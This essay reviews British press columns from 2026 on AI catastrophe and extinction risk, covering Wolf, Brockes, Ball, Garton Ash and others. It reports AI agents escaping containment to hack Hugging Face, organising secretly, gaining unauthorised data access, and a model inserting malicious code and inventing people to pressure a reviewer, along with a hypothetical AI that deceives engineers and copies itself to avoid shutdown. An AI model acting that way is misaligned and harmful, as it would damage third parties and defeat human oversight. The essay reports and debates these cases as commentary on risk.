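Behr also assumed that the debate would have to wait for a market crash, but in 2026 it went ahead without one. Fortune (2026) reported in July that many political leaders were growing nervous about AI, and quoted one who warned that companies were racing towards superintelligence while admitting that it could threaten humanity's existence. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, and a day later the researcher Jacob Coxon announced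 that he had resigned from Anthropic over the danger, as UnHerd (2026) reported. Sobel and Coxon were both worried about how capable the technology was becoming.

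## Columns of January to August 2026

In 2023, columnists writing about dangerous AI could cite some worried scientists and a chatbot that had made threats. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had broken into a real company. That incident, an essay by Dario Amodei and a new model from his company Anthropic gave British columnists most of their new material.

Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology" in January. The American news site Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), quotes his description of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", some 50 million minds more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, which might exist by about 2027. He worried most about biology, where he saw a serious risk of an attack that killed millions, and he also counted AI companies among the dangers. He expected little restraint because AI was "such a glittering prize". That is a candid admission, since he is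 competing for the prize himself, but it also gives him an excuse to continue.

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. The model could find and exploit serious security flaws in every major operating system and browser by itself, according to *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* (2026), a guest essay in The Spectator by the campaigner Andrea Miotti. Miotti used it to argue that AI systems had become threats in their own right. Mythos is strong evidence about capability and misuse, but the ability to break into systems does not imply a desire to do so. The skill also helps defenders, who can repair a flaw once they know about it. *Wednesday 26 August, 2026*, a blog post by The Observer's technology columnist, Naughton (2026), reproduces a chart in which the number of publicly recorded software flaws rises almost vertically after Mythos arrives.

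The journalist Bryant (2026) recounts in *The Perfect Apocalypse* how, in July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents got out of the closed environments meant to contain them and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked its own models and found three cases in which they had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' data. The software developer Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, was not surprised, and compared the incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The companies had been testing how well their models could hack, so the agents did not come up with the idea by themselves. But Hugging Face was a real victim, unlike the one researchers made up for the blackmail test of 2025.

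### Emma Brockes questions ChatGPT

The Guardian columnist Emma Brockes turned to the subject in April, before the break-in. In *It’s finally happened*, Brockes (2026) admits that she had never given AI "more than two seconds' thought". She had worried about her income and the jobs her children would find in ten years, and had decided to boycott ChatGPT, which she didn't use. Then she read a long New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

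Brockes was alarmed first by Altman himself. She summarised the article as portraying a "corporate grifter" whom one would hesitate to put in charge of a branch of Ryman, the stationery chain. The article also described an AI that tricks its engineers into thinking it obeys them, copies itself to secret servers so that nobody can turn it off, and in extreme cases seizes the power grid or the nuclear arsenal. Brockes had thought such things fanciful. But Altman, who now promised that "we'll all get better stuff", had written in 2015 that a superhuman machine could kill everyone without being evil, because it might pursue some other goal without caring about people.

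Brockes connects this change of tone to OpenAI's becoming mainly a profit-making business. The timing doesn't fit neatly, because Altman was still talking about "lights out for all of us" in early 2023, after OpenAI had been taking Microsoft's money for years. His character matters to anyone deciding whether to believe OpenAI's assurances, but it matters much less to the technical problem, since even a completely honest chief executive would not know how to align a superintelligence.

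She then asked ChatGPT to summarise the New Yorker article, and it called Altman "a highly influential but controversial figure". When she typed in her fear of joining a "permanent underclass", it replied that people's lives are much more fluid than the term suggests. She found this reply sweet and "wholly witless", and thought it dangerous that AI seemed so harmless. She argued that people judge AI by the product they use at home, which is so far from what an army or a criminal might do with it that the greatest danger is "a failure of imagination".

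Her experiment shows only that ChatGPT seems harmless in conversation, which hardly anyone would dispute. Everything she says about whether something dangerous lies behind that manner comes from the New Yorker. A harmless program could have given the same two answers. This could support Brockes, since it means that chatting to a bot is a poor way to find out how dangerous it is. The same objection would then apply to Jonathan Freedland's judgment in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing chatbot was sinister.

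The bland summary also does not show that ChatGPT was biased in OpenAI's favour. She could have tested for that by asking it to summarise an equally hostile article about one of Altman's rivals. Her other question was about money, so the reassuring answer is not evidence about the risk of extinction. Mythos would have been a better example for her argument, because its maker, Anthropic, also sells a polite chatbot to the public.

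On 13 April the Guardian printed a letter that may have been a reply to her, since it made the same complaint. *Don't make Marshal Foch's mistake on AI* (Rand, 2026) compared the complacency of today's leaders with the French army's failure of imagination before 1940, which the historian Marc Bloch described in *Strange Defeat*. The comparison suits governments that have AI and don't see what it will change, because France had plenty of tanks in 1940 and used them badly. It suits loss of control less well, because people controlled the German tanks.

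### The Financial Times after Mythos

QOSHE (2026), a website that collects newspaper opinion, lists 44 Financial Times articles on AI published between 4 March and 17 June. Nearly all are opinion pieces or leaders, and many are about jobs, share prices and data centres. None of the headlines or the summaries under them mentions extinction.

Several writers compared AI to nuclear technology instead. A piece on Mythos of 14 April likened AI to the atomic bomb, arguing that the world is different once somebody can build one. A leader of 27 May was about preventing a "Chernobyl moment" and welcomed, as a first step, a White House order on testing the most advanced models. The paper had complained in April that America trusted the AI industry too much to police itself, and in June it complained that the White House's controls on Anthropic were "capricious". These leaders are compatible, because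 a newspaper can support regulation and still object when the government applies it on a whim.

### Martin Wolf's three columns

Martin Wolf wrote about AI in the paper in three consecutive weeks that June. In "A guide for the perplexed on AI", which a blogger reposted as *Martin Wolf on the AI Bubble* (2026), he asked whether the technology was a boon, a bane or a bubble. He thought the market looked like a bubble but the technology was real. Nvidia's profits had soared along with its share price, whereas the profits of Cisco, the star of the dotcom boom, had only doubled in the two years to July 2000. If the bubble burst, he expected it to be more like the railway booms, which left useful track behind, than the South Sea bubble, which left very little.

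For the other two answers, he worked with ChatGPT to list ten benefits and ten harms. Loss of human control and accountability came first among the harms, and lethal new weapons, especially pathogens, came second. He found both lists entirely plausible. He concluded that humanity would "pause the whole thing" if it had any collective sense and were able to stop itself, but that it had neither the sense nor the ability. Wolf also called AI "existential", but he meant that it might change almost everything, which is a much weaker claim than that it might end civilisation.

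A week later, in *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, which the Irish Times reprinted, Wolf divided the dangers into three classes. The first was a collapse in fundamental human values, by which he mainly meant the loss of accountability. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had announced a "non-human corporation", and Wolf pointed out that a criminal chief executive can go to prison but a program can't. He asked who would answer for war crimes once AI directed robot armies. He also wondered whether people would go on struggling to understand things or wait to be spoon-fed. The second class was specific dangers, such as lethal pathogens and attacks on the computer systems that almost everything depends on, of which Mythos had given "a glimpse". The third was widespread disruption, which he mostly left for the following week.

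Loss of control does not fit easily into any of these classes. Accountability is about whom to punish after a machine has done harm, and a society could have excellent rules on that and still be unable to stop the machine. Wolf gives loss of control little space. He mentions that the economist Noah Smith thinks AI will seize the world and calls this provocative, but does not discuss it further. In none of the three columns does he discuss whether AI might kill everyone. He comes closest in the third, where he writes that civilisation "might not survive" the shocks and economic disruptions AI threatens.

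### A disarmament treaty between America and China

Wolf took his diagnosis from a working paper for the Hoover Institution, in which the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. As Wolf reports the argument, the US government leaves its companies alone largely because it is afraid of losing to China, so controlling the companies requires an agreement with China. Wolf proposed that the two countries identify the biggest dangers and agree on "some sort of AI disarmament treaty".

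Ferguson doesn't say what either country would give up. During the Cold War, each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, but an AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy. The data centres where companies train the largest models would be easier to inspect, so an enforceable treaty would probably limit training. Wolf had seen little hope of effective global limits in January 2025, and Ferguson saw "little sign" of an agreement.

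On 15 June, in the same week, an opinion piece in the QOSHE list attacked Washington for suspending access to Mythos. The American government had evidently restrained a leading company without any treaty. But the piece's headline called the suspension "a gift to China", an objection that reflects the pressure Ferguson describes. The episode suggests a small correction to the argument. An agreement may not be necessary to impose controls, but it would make them much easier to keep.

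### Liability, testing and a share of the money

In the third column, the Financial Times' *We have to manage the AI revolution* (2026), Wolf proposed that owners, managers and officials face civil and criminal penalties for damage that AI causes, and that new AI software pass tests before release, as medicines do. He said both sets of rules would have to be global because the companies compete internationally, ideally with America and China at the centre. He thought it might not be a bad thing that the European Union was acting as the regulator of first, or last, resort.

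Financial penalties work best against moderate harms. A company that would already go bankrupt after killing ten thousand people has no further financial reason to avoid killing ten million. Prison for managers is a better deterrent, and testing is better still because it comes before the harm. But testing would need to start earlier than Wolf suggests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a month later did so during a test, so a rule about releasing products would not have covered them.

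Wolf's last proposal was that "a good part of the increased income and wealth must be shared". He thought there was a good chance that AI would eventually devastate the labour market and concentrate wealth and political power in very few hands, until autocrats overthrew democracy. He presented both sides of the debate about jobs. The International Labour Organization had found that one worker in four had an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, but that only 3.3 per cent of employment was in the most exposed category. AI had greatly increased the number of new apps without a matching rise in their use. The investor Vinod Khosla, by contrast, was certain that AI would do 80 per cent of the work in 80 per cent of jobs.

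Wolf accepted that scepticism about the speed of change was justified, but agreed with Khosla about preparing for it: "Uncertainty justifies readiness, not complacency." This is a better answer to expert disagreement than Paul Krugman's refusal, a year earlier, to forecast.

He did not say how governments should share the money. His newspaper discussed two methods that month: a new tax code, which Khosla wanted, and a sovereign wealth fund, which others were pushing for. A leading article, however, dismissed Donald Trump's plan for an AI fund as good politics and "bad economics". Either method might make unemployment bearable and stop a few owners from buying the political system, but neither would protect people from a pathogen.

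### What changed in Wolf's view

Wolf ended his May 2023 column by predicting that the AI revolution would continue, and he proposed no policy. His prediction in 2026 is almost the same. He writes that people should certainly try to regulate AI, but that "in all probability, the attempt will fail". In both years he explains his prediction by calling AI "polyvalent", meaning that it has too many uses for one set of rules.

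His view of what people should do has changed. In 2023 he asked whether we could control AI and answered that we could not, but he did not consider whether a halt would be desirable. By June 2026 he thought that a sensible species would pause, and that citizens should demand controls even if they expected to be disappointed. He defended this on democratic grounds. Some people had told him that he had no right to comment because he was not an expert, and he replied that everyone has a right to help decide how to manage a dangerous technology, as they did with the atomic bomb.

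He also warned of two dangers he had not mentioned in 2023, pathogens and cyberattacks, and made them central to his case for a treaty.

He also changed his mind about precedents, apparently within a fortnight. On 3 June he repeated his 2023 argument that drug regulation is no model for AI, and added that nuclear controls are no model either. But he called for a disarmament treaty on 10 June and for testing like that of medicines on 17 June. These columns can be reconciled. AI as a whole may be too varied to regulate like a drug, but an inspector can still test whether a particular model will help someone make a pathogen. He never makes this argument, though it would have been a good reply to his pessimism in 2023.

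In 2023, Wolf mentioned Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google but proposed nothing in response to experts' fears. Three years later, he was struck by a post in which Anthropic said that it was delegating more and more of AI development to AI, and that slowing down "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible. If even Anthropic was afraid, he wrote, everyone else had more reason to be. The post is better evidence than a resignation because the company was describing its own work. The only good news Wolf saw was that the public had also become worried, which might make regulation politically possible.

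### Doubters in the Observer and the Spectator

John Naughton remained more worried about corporations than about machines. In "The future according to Silicon Valley", an Observer column that he posted on his blog in *Wednesday 5 August, 2026* (Naughton, 2026), he asks why technology leaders "talk such nonsense". He cites Amodei, who predicted that AI could abolish half of entry-level jobs within a few years and that it would cut cancer deaths by 95 per cent, and Elon Musk, who said that work would become optional. Naughton's answer is that nearly all of them are men with a narrow scientific education who treat politics and public health as puzzles with a computable answer, an approach the writer Evgeny Morozov calls "solutionism".

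He then describes the society that the economist Branko Milanović expects if nobody restrains AI. At the bottom is a "surplus population" whose skills are obsolete. If it grew to between 15 and 20 per cent of the labour force, it could become politically explosive, and the state would have to keep it quiet with benefits and cheap entertainment. Above it are service workers on low or moderate wages who fear joining it. Professionals with high salaries and substantial capital are next, and now make up about 3 per cent of Americans. At the top, several thousand technology lords own the machines. Naughton calls this a dystopia created by how people share AI's gains, "not by malicious AI".

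Milanović's technology lords can rule only if the machines continue to obey them. The model therefore assumes that alignment works, so it can't be a reason to think that loss of control is unlikely. Naughton's portrait of Amodei as a man who thinks that algorithms can solve everything is incomplete. In January Amodei wrote an essay about how his own industry might help to kill millions of people, which such a man would be unlikely to write. Naughton doesn't mention the essay, or the Hugging Face break-in a few weeks before.

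Brief searches found no column on AI catastrophe from these months in the Times, the Sunday Times or the Telegraph. The nearest are two columns in the Spectator, a magazine and so outside the five newspapers. In May, The Spectator's *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026) appeared in "No sacred cows", normally Toby Young's column. It mocks a documentary about Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive whom it calls "the Al Gore of AI", and dismisses his warning that people will soon be at the mercy of a superior intelligence. The comparison with climate change will persuade only readers who already think climate scientists exaggerate, and those who accept the science may draw the opposite conclusion.

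The Spectator's *The utter utopian unwisdom of AI bros* (2026) was more uneasy. It ran on 1 August in the usual slot of Charles Moore, who also writes for the Telegraph. Reading Sebastian Mallaby's book about Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had left the columnist with "foreboding", largely about the sort of men who make AI. Only four women appear in the book's index. Naughton made much the same complaint that week from the other side of politics.

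### Timothy Garton Ash and an AI Hiroshima

The historian Garton Ash (2026) wrote *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* from Silicon Valley on 23 August and published it in his own newsletter. Three days later Naughton posted an extract under a different headline, about whether people would protect themselves even after an AI disaster as bad as Hiroshima. The Guardian very probably ran the piece, since Garton Ash is one of its columnists and that headline is in its format, but searches found no copy on the paper's site.

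A friend at Stanford had welcomed Garton Ash to "the foothills of the singularity". People there expected recursive self-improvement within a couple of years. Garton Ash could not tell whether they were right, and wrote that there would probably be a stock-market crash if they were wrong. He thought "elementary prudence" required people to think about the possibility anyway.

Garton Ash separates two probabilities. The first is p(doom), the usual shorthand for the chance of human extinction, which Hinton had put at 50 per cent "because I haven't got a clue how to estimate the real number". Dividing the future into extinction and survival, and treating them as equally likely, gives Hinton's figure. Someone who knew no more than Hinton but divided it into extinction, survival under human control and survival under machine control would get 33 per cent. Garton Ash sensibly says that he has no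 idea what p(doom) is, but he is sure that the second probability, "p(somedisaster)", the chance of some AI disaster, is over 90 per cent. He cites Jen Easterly, the former head of America's cybersecurity agency, who expected a very significant event affecting critical infrastructure within four to six months.

Keeping these two numbers apart is useful because the risks they describe require different policies. If a disaster is nearly certain but limited, governments should repair their software and stock up on vaccines. They would have to prevent extinction, because it allows no recovery. The 90 per cent is also a safe prediction, since Garton Ash sets no date and does not say how bad the disaster must be. Easterly's prediction is bolder and easier to check. After separating the two numbers, Garton Ash partly joins them again when he writes about the collective action needed "to safeguard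 our species", since only the first number is about extinction.

Garton Ash has better evidence about the machines than Freedland had in 2023. Before attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had secretly organised themselves into what they called a "swarm". When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos online, the model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to put pressure on the human reviewer. Garton Ash concludes that such agents "will steal, lie, bully and blackmail" to reach the goals people give them. "Will" is too strong for a handful of incidents, but it would be hard to deny that agents can do these things. The incidents fit Hinton's argument that power is useful for almost any goal, and they didn't require the evolved desire to dominate that the Guardian's letter-writer in 2023 said AI lacked.

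He also asked Claude whether OpenAI's agents had been wrong. Claude said they had, but that it would resist blaming them. He summed up the rest of its answer as "Blame it on the humans who trained them!"

More than a thousand people working at the leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a letter calling for a deliberate slowdown. Garton Ash thinks they are obviously right, but doubts that a slowdown will happen. Chatham House, the foreign-policy think tank, had argued that only a major crisis would make governments cooperate on AI. He finds this too optimistic, because even then companies would still be competing for profit, and America and China for power. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which belonged to only a handful of states.

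What happened after Hiroshima supports his pessimism. Freedland had cited the postwar years as an example of governments containing a dangerous technology, but they took a long time to do it. An American plan to put atomic energy under international control failed at the United Nations, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the first treaty limiting nuclear tests came in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had nearly caused a war. Several governments wanted the bomb because they had seen at Hiroshima how much power it gave the country that owned it.

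The "Chernobyl moment" in the Financial Times leader is a more hopeful comparison. Five months after the reactor exploded in 1986, during the Cold War, the Americans and the Soviets both signed conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping with the consequences. A burning reactor gave nobody an advantage, so no rival had a reason to copy it. Governments might react as they did to Chernobyl if agents like those in July escaped again and did much more damage, but Hiroshima would be the better guide if a state used AI to win a war. The 1986 conventions did not close any reactors, however, so similar agreements on AI might not bring the slowdown Garton Ash wants.

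People might also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. The AI companies respond that the danger was always the wrong people having the technology, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend everyone against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the AI into helping, they say that a smarter AI would have noticed the trick. Garton Ash's two rivalries would make both excuses easier to accept, because each gives a government a reason to want its own companies to continue.

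## Columns since September 2026, when the extinction debate reached the wider public

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 7 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. According to UnHerd (2026), the case for the bill included a claim that the bosses of AI companies saw a 10 to 25 per cent chance of the technology killing everyone. But according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), at least one of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had given that estimate for a catastrophic outcome, which would not necessarily kill everyone.

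### A resignation and an essay

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic the next day. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In a post on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" their technology might kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt", as Williamson (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*.

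As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate against the pressure on the people doing it, though he did not call it fake. They could see the danger but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. Ian Hogarth had said nearly the same in April 2023, but he relied on an unnamed dinner guest and private conversations, whereas Coxon described his own colleagues under his own name.

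One of those colleagues, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then agreed with him in public, replying that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also said the risk from present models was low.

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to Forlini (2026), who complained in Fortune that Coxon had not told anyone what to do about the danger. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who read it will be much lower. But the story spread widely, and even Gaydio, a British radio station for LGBT listeners, covered Hubinger's estimate. It reported that the former minister Darren Jones had cited the estimate in a letter asking the prime minister, Andy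 Burnham, for a new multinational treaty on AI.

Earlier resignations had drawn less attention. Fortune (2026) suggests that the public had changed more than the warnings had. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, people were mostly astonished by ChatGPT, and nobody was campaigning against data centres. American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, so Coxon had a large audience that already disliked the industry. This plausibly explains why people listened to him.

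That weekend, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Bryant reported its warning that swarms of rogue AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Amodei wanted AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to have outside evaluators working within the companies. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to set common safety standards, and governments to coordinate with authoritarian states "to the extent this is possible", in a passage Ferguson (2026) quotes in *AIpocalypse Now*.

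The most useful of these proposals is the one for evaluators. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have noticed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. But Anthropic was not an ideal advocate for the idea. Gaydio also relayed a Financial Times report, published a few days before the essay, that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing.

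### What the percentages measure

The estimates newspaper readers now had did not all refer to the same event. Axios listed values of p(doom) from Elon Musk's 20 per cent to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 per cent. Yann LeCun, who still thought the fear overblown, said that any figure was a wild guess and that doom was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these people meant the death of everyone, while others included the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control that most people might survive.

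Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, joined OpenAI that week to work on safety. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" and wrote that "most people could die" if that happened. The headline refers to extinction, but Christiano's statement allows for survivors and is about existential risk in the wider sense.

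Hubinger did mean extinction, but he was talking about a longer period than Coxon. Coxon's "end of the decade" is about four years away, and Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. A person could hold Hubinger's view and still think Coxon's deadline is much too early.

A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1 per cent a year. That is roughly the chance that a British man in his early sixties will die within a year, but the extinction risk would apply to his grandchildren too. Hubinger would presumably not spread the risk evenly, since he thinks today's models pose little risk, but the comparison helps explain the public's reaction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, while almost nobody would board an aircraft with those odds of crashing.

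### Martin Wolf on slowing down

Searches of the five newspapers found one column about these events, by Martin Wolf of the Financial Times. Wolf had written about AI in three consecutive weeks in June, and said that month that humanity would pause if it had any collective sense. In *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), an Irish Times reprint dated 21 September, he now advises slowing innovation, which he accepts will be hard, both practically and politically, but calls the right decision.

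The headline makes a good point about extinction. Someone who predicts an ordinary disaster can expect people to listen afterwards, as they listened after 2008 to the few economists who had worried about mortgages, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. Billions of people could still learn from a pathogen release or cyberattack, the dangers Wolf emphasised in June, even if it killed a million. The case for acting early is therefore much stronger for loss of control than for most misuse.

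It is hard in practice to know whether a rival has slowed down, though Amodei's embedded evaluators might help in companies that let them in. The political difficulty is mostly China. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, a commentary for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) advised taking Anthropic's warning seriously without using it as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. It is reasonable to have this suspicion of any plan in which the leading companies write the standards. One test is whether the rules would slow Anthropic as much as they would slow a new competitor.

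Two weeks after Sobel introduced the bill, ControlAI's Andrea Miotti (2026) went much further than Wolf. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in the American magazine Time, Miotti wrote that governments should not wait for "another warning shot". Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of the Guardian, was much less hopeful about governments. In *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, published in the magazine Prospect, he wrote that the technology was developing so fast that even its makers did not understand it, let alone lawmakers. But Parliament could limit the computing power that a company may use in training without knowing how the resulting model works, and that lack of knowledge is one of the better reasons to set a limit.

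Searches found no column on AI catastrophe from these months by Jonathan Freedland, Rafael Behr or Gaby Hinsliff in the Guardian, or by John Naughton in the Observer. They found none by William Hague, James Marriott, Matthew Syed or Hugo Rifkind in the Times titles, by Ambrose Evans-Pritchard, Andrew Orlowski or Allister Heath in the Telegraph, or by John Thornhill or Gideon Rachman in the Financial Times. Some of them very probably wrote one. The science writer Philip Ball complained in October about "all the column inches" that Coxon and Hubinger had received. Paywalls may have hidden columns in the Times and the Telegraph from the searches, but the Guardian's website is free. Wolf was not new to the subject, so the searches identified no newspaper columnist who first took it up that autumn.

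### Philip Ball against the insiders

In two magazine articles, Ball made the fullest British case against the warnings. The first, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), appeared in the weekly New World. In it, he accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but complains that journalists let them make enormous claims without asking for reasons.

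Ball gives two examples. When CNN asked Coxon to explain how AI might cause extinction, Coxon pointed to the attack on Hugging Face. Ball thinks the interviewer should have replied, "That's all you've got?", since anyone who read the news could have given the same answer. He also says nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his figure of 10 per cent, which Ball thinks was "plucked out of thin air".

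Ball is right that an attack on one company's computers is a long way from human extinction, and a good interviewer would have asked about the steps in between. But Coxon's evidence was public, which counts in his favour, because anyone could look up what happened to Hugging Face and judge whether he was exaggerating.

The objection to the 10 per cent figure is weaker than it seems. Nobody can count past human extinctions to get a frequency, so Hubinger's number, like any other estimate, can only express a degree of belief. Someone who says the risk is too small to bother with must think it is below some level, perhaps one in a million, and that figure has no better basis. If nobody can defend an estimate, people should be less sure in both directions, which does not justify calling the fear a fantasy.

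Ball is more persuasive on who was to blame in July. Many reports said that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the company had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball writes that the operators could have switched it off at any time "had they been paying attention". He also objects to Amodei talking about agents as though they were a natural phenomenon, like a virus. Kenan Malik made a similar complaint in 2023, accusing people of using machines to avoid responsibility for their own decisions.

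The incident is just as alarming if OpenAI is to blame. An off switch is useful only when someone is watching, and a company can fail to notice 1,200 agents attacking another business. Coxon mainly accused both companies of behaving irresponsibly, and Mitchell's account of the missing security measures is some of the best evidence for that. The comparison with a virus need not excuse anyone either, since people generally blame the laboratory when a virus escapes from one.

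Ball wanted laws against the harm AI already does through fraud, sexual images of children, breaches of copyright and political fakes. He cited Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who thinks existential threats may, intentionally or not, create a smokescreen for such dangers. British politics that week gives this view some support, since Jones's letter cited Hubinger and not the victims of fraud. But Parliament can deal with both kinds of risk, and an embedded evaluator looking for escaped agents could also check whether a model produces images of child abuse.

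Ball's second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect* on 7 October, goes further and argues that extinction is a story imposed by the AI industry. He says technology companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and combined it with old tales of intelligent machines and the belief that technical progress is inevitable. In his view, politicians and journalists accepted the industry's terms because they were poorly equipped to criticise scientists. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, could only say, "Wow. Oh my god."

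The history in the same article does not fit this account well. Ball mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company. He also mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to shut down the companies' work. I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, when there was no AI industry to promote. The companies have repeated the story and may have profited from it, but they did not start it.

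Ball says the real counter-argument concerns how the claims are framed, not the probabilities. An argument about framing can explain why Derbyshire was so easily shocked, but to show that Hinton's answer was wrong, Ball would have to dispute one of the claims about capability, alignment, competition or control.

### Whether the speaker's interest matters

The Irish writer Mark O'Connell (2026) shared Ball's suspicion that predictions of doom are good for business. His Irish Times piece, *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, argued that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and serve the industry's "abysmal hunger for investment capital". Axios noted that Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, in an offering that could value it at $2 trillion, and that some people read Hubinger's post as a calculated attempt to stir up fear.

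If Anthropic would talk about extinction whether or not the danger were real, because such talk raises its share price, then its warnings would not be evidence for or against the danger. A sensible reader would ignore them and judge the risk from evidence that does not depend on Anthropic's word, such as the attack on Hugging Face and the lack of any proven method of aligning a superintelligence.

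Some parts of the warning also serve the speaker better than others. Investors might enjoy hearing "Our technology may become immensely powerful", but "We do not yet have a plan" for controlling it is much harder to use in a sales brochure, because it invites regulators to intervene and gives customers a reason to be nervous. Hubinger said both. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, which makes the charge of salesmanship even weaker in his case.

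Ball also argues that working in AI makes people worse forecasters, and that most of the industry's predictions have been wrong. This is partly true, since people who spend their days on a technology tend to overrate it, as two Oxford professors argued in the Sunday Times in 2023. But they sometimes underestimate it too. Hubinger said that the use of AI to build smarter AI was "happening faster than we thought", which means that Anthropic's own staff had expected the development that worried them most to come more slowly.

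Andrew Doyle, a British writer and comedian, sided with the insiders on 10 September. He listed people who had left leading companies with a warning: Hinton in 2023, OpenAI's head of alignment, Jan Leike, in 2024, and Anthropic's Mrinank Sharma in February 2026. Doyle thought people could too easily dismiss them as doom-mongers, because the public had grown tired of failed predictions, such as one ecologist's claim that there would be no humans on Earth by 2026. His list is limited because it omits insiders who felt calm and stayed in their jobs, though Hubinger had also stayed, and he agreed with Coxon.

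A year earlier, in the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), the reviewer had complained that Yudkowsky and Soares remembered warnings that people wrongly ignored, such as those about leaded petrol, but forgot predictions that failed, such as those about the millennium bug and Malthus's about population. But the reviewer conceded that "a serial doom-monger" can still be right.

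### Resilience instead of a ban

Timandra Harkness, a writer and broadcaster, responded to Sobel's bill in UnHerd on 10 September. She took AI's growing powers seriously. She wrote that it was beginning to show agency, though not consciousness, and that when given a simple task it would look for a solution without regard for laws or morals. But she thought a ban would be futile and wanted governments to repair the country's infrastructure instead. A fire at one substation had closed Heathrow, and a brief failure of air traffic control had caused chaos that week. She argued that a superintelligent machine was "the least of our worries" if an airport could not survive a fire.

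Her proposal would help with many of the likelier disasters. In August, Garton Ash had distinguished between the chance of some AI disaster and the chance of extinction. Stronger power stations and better backups reduce the damage from disasters short of extinction, regardless of the cause, so governments should probably pay for these measures even if AI never improves again.

The conclusion about superintelligence does not follow, however, because a house with a broken lock is at greater risk from burglars than one with a good lock. Harkness also doubted that AI could end all human life, because people had survived famines, plagues, volcanoes and ice ages. None of those disasters could study people's defences and look for a way round them. A species about to die out could also make this argument, since it too would have survived until then.

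Her better objection is that the bill may be impossible to enforce. A British law would not bind the American and Chinese companies. It would affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but the company might move the research abroad. Sobel's bill makes most sense as a first step towards the sort of treaty that Jones and Wolf wanted.

### Fear and imagination

British magazines published columns expressing almost every degree of alarm. Three days before the bill, The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) reported that a small Russian drone had killed three civilians at a Ukrainian petrol station in July. Its operators had sent it there, but an onboard chip chose the final target. The writer thought London felt as it had in February 2020, just before the pandemic. The drone is a serious example of people giving a machine the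 decision to kill, but it is weak evidence of loss of control because it did what its owners built it to do.

At the other extreme, *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026), a newsletter essay, argues that elites are obsessed with the end of the world while most people have bigger problems. Robbins compares these elites with Archbishop Wulfstan, who told the English in 1014 that the world was nearing its end, while a Viking army was ravaging the country. Wulfstan was wrong about the apocalypse but had good reason to be afraid. King Æthelred's plan to defeat the army with three days of prayer had failed, and within two years a Danish king ruled England. The story is therefore a better argument for preparing for danger than for being bored by warnings about it.

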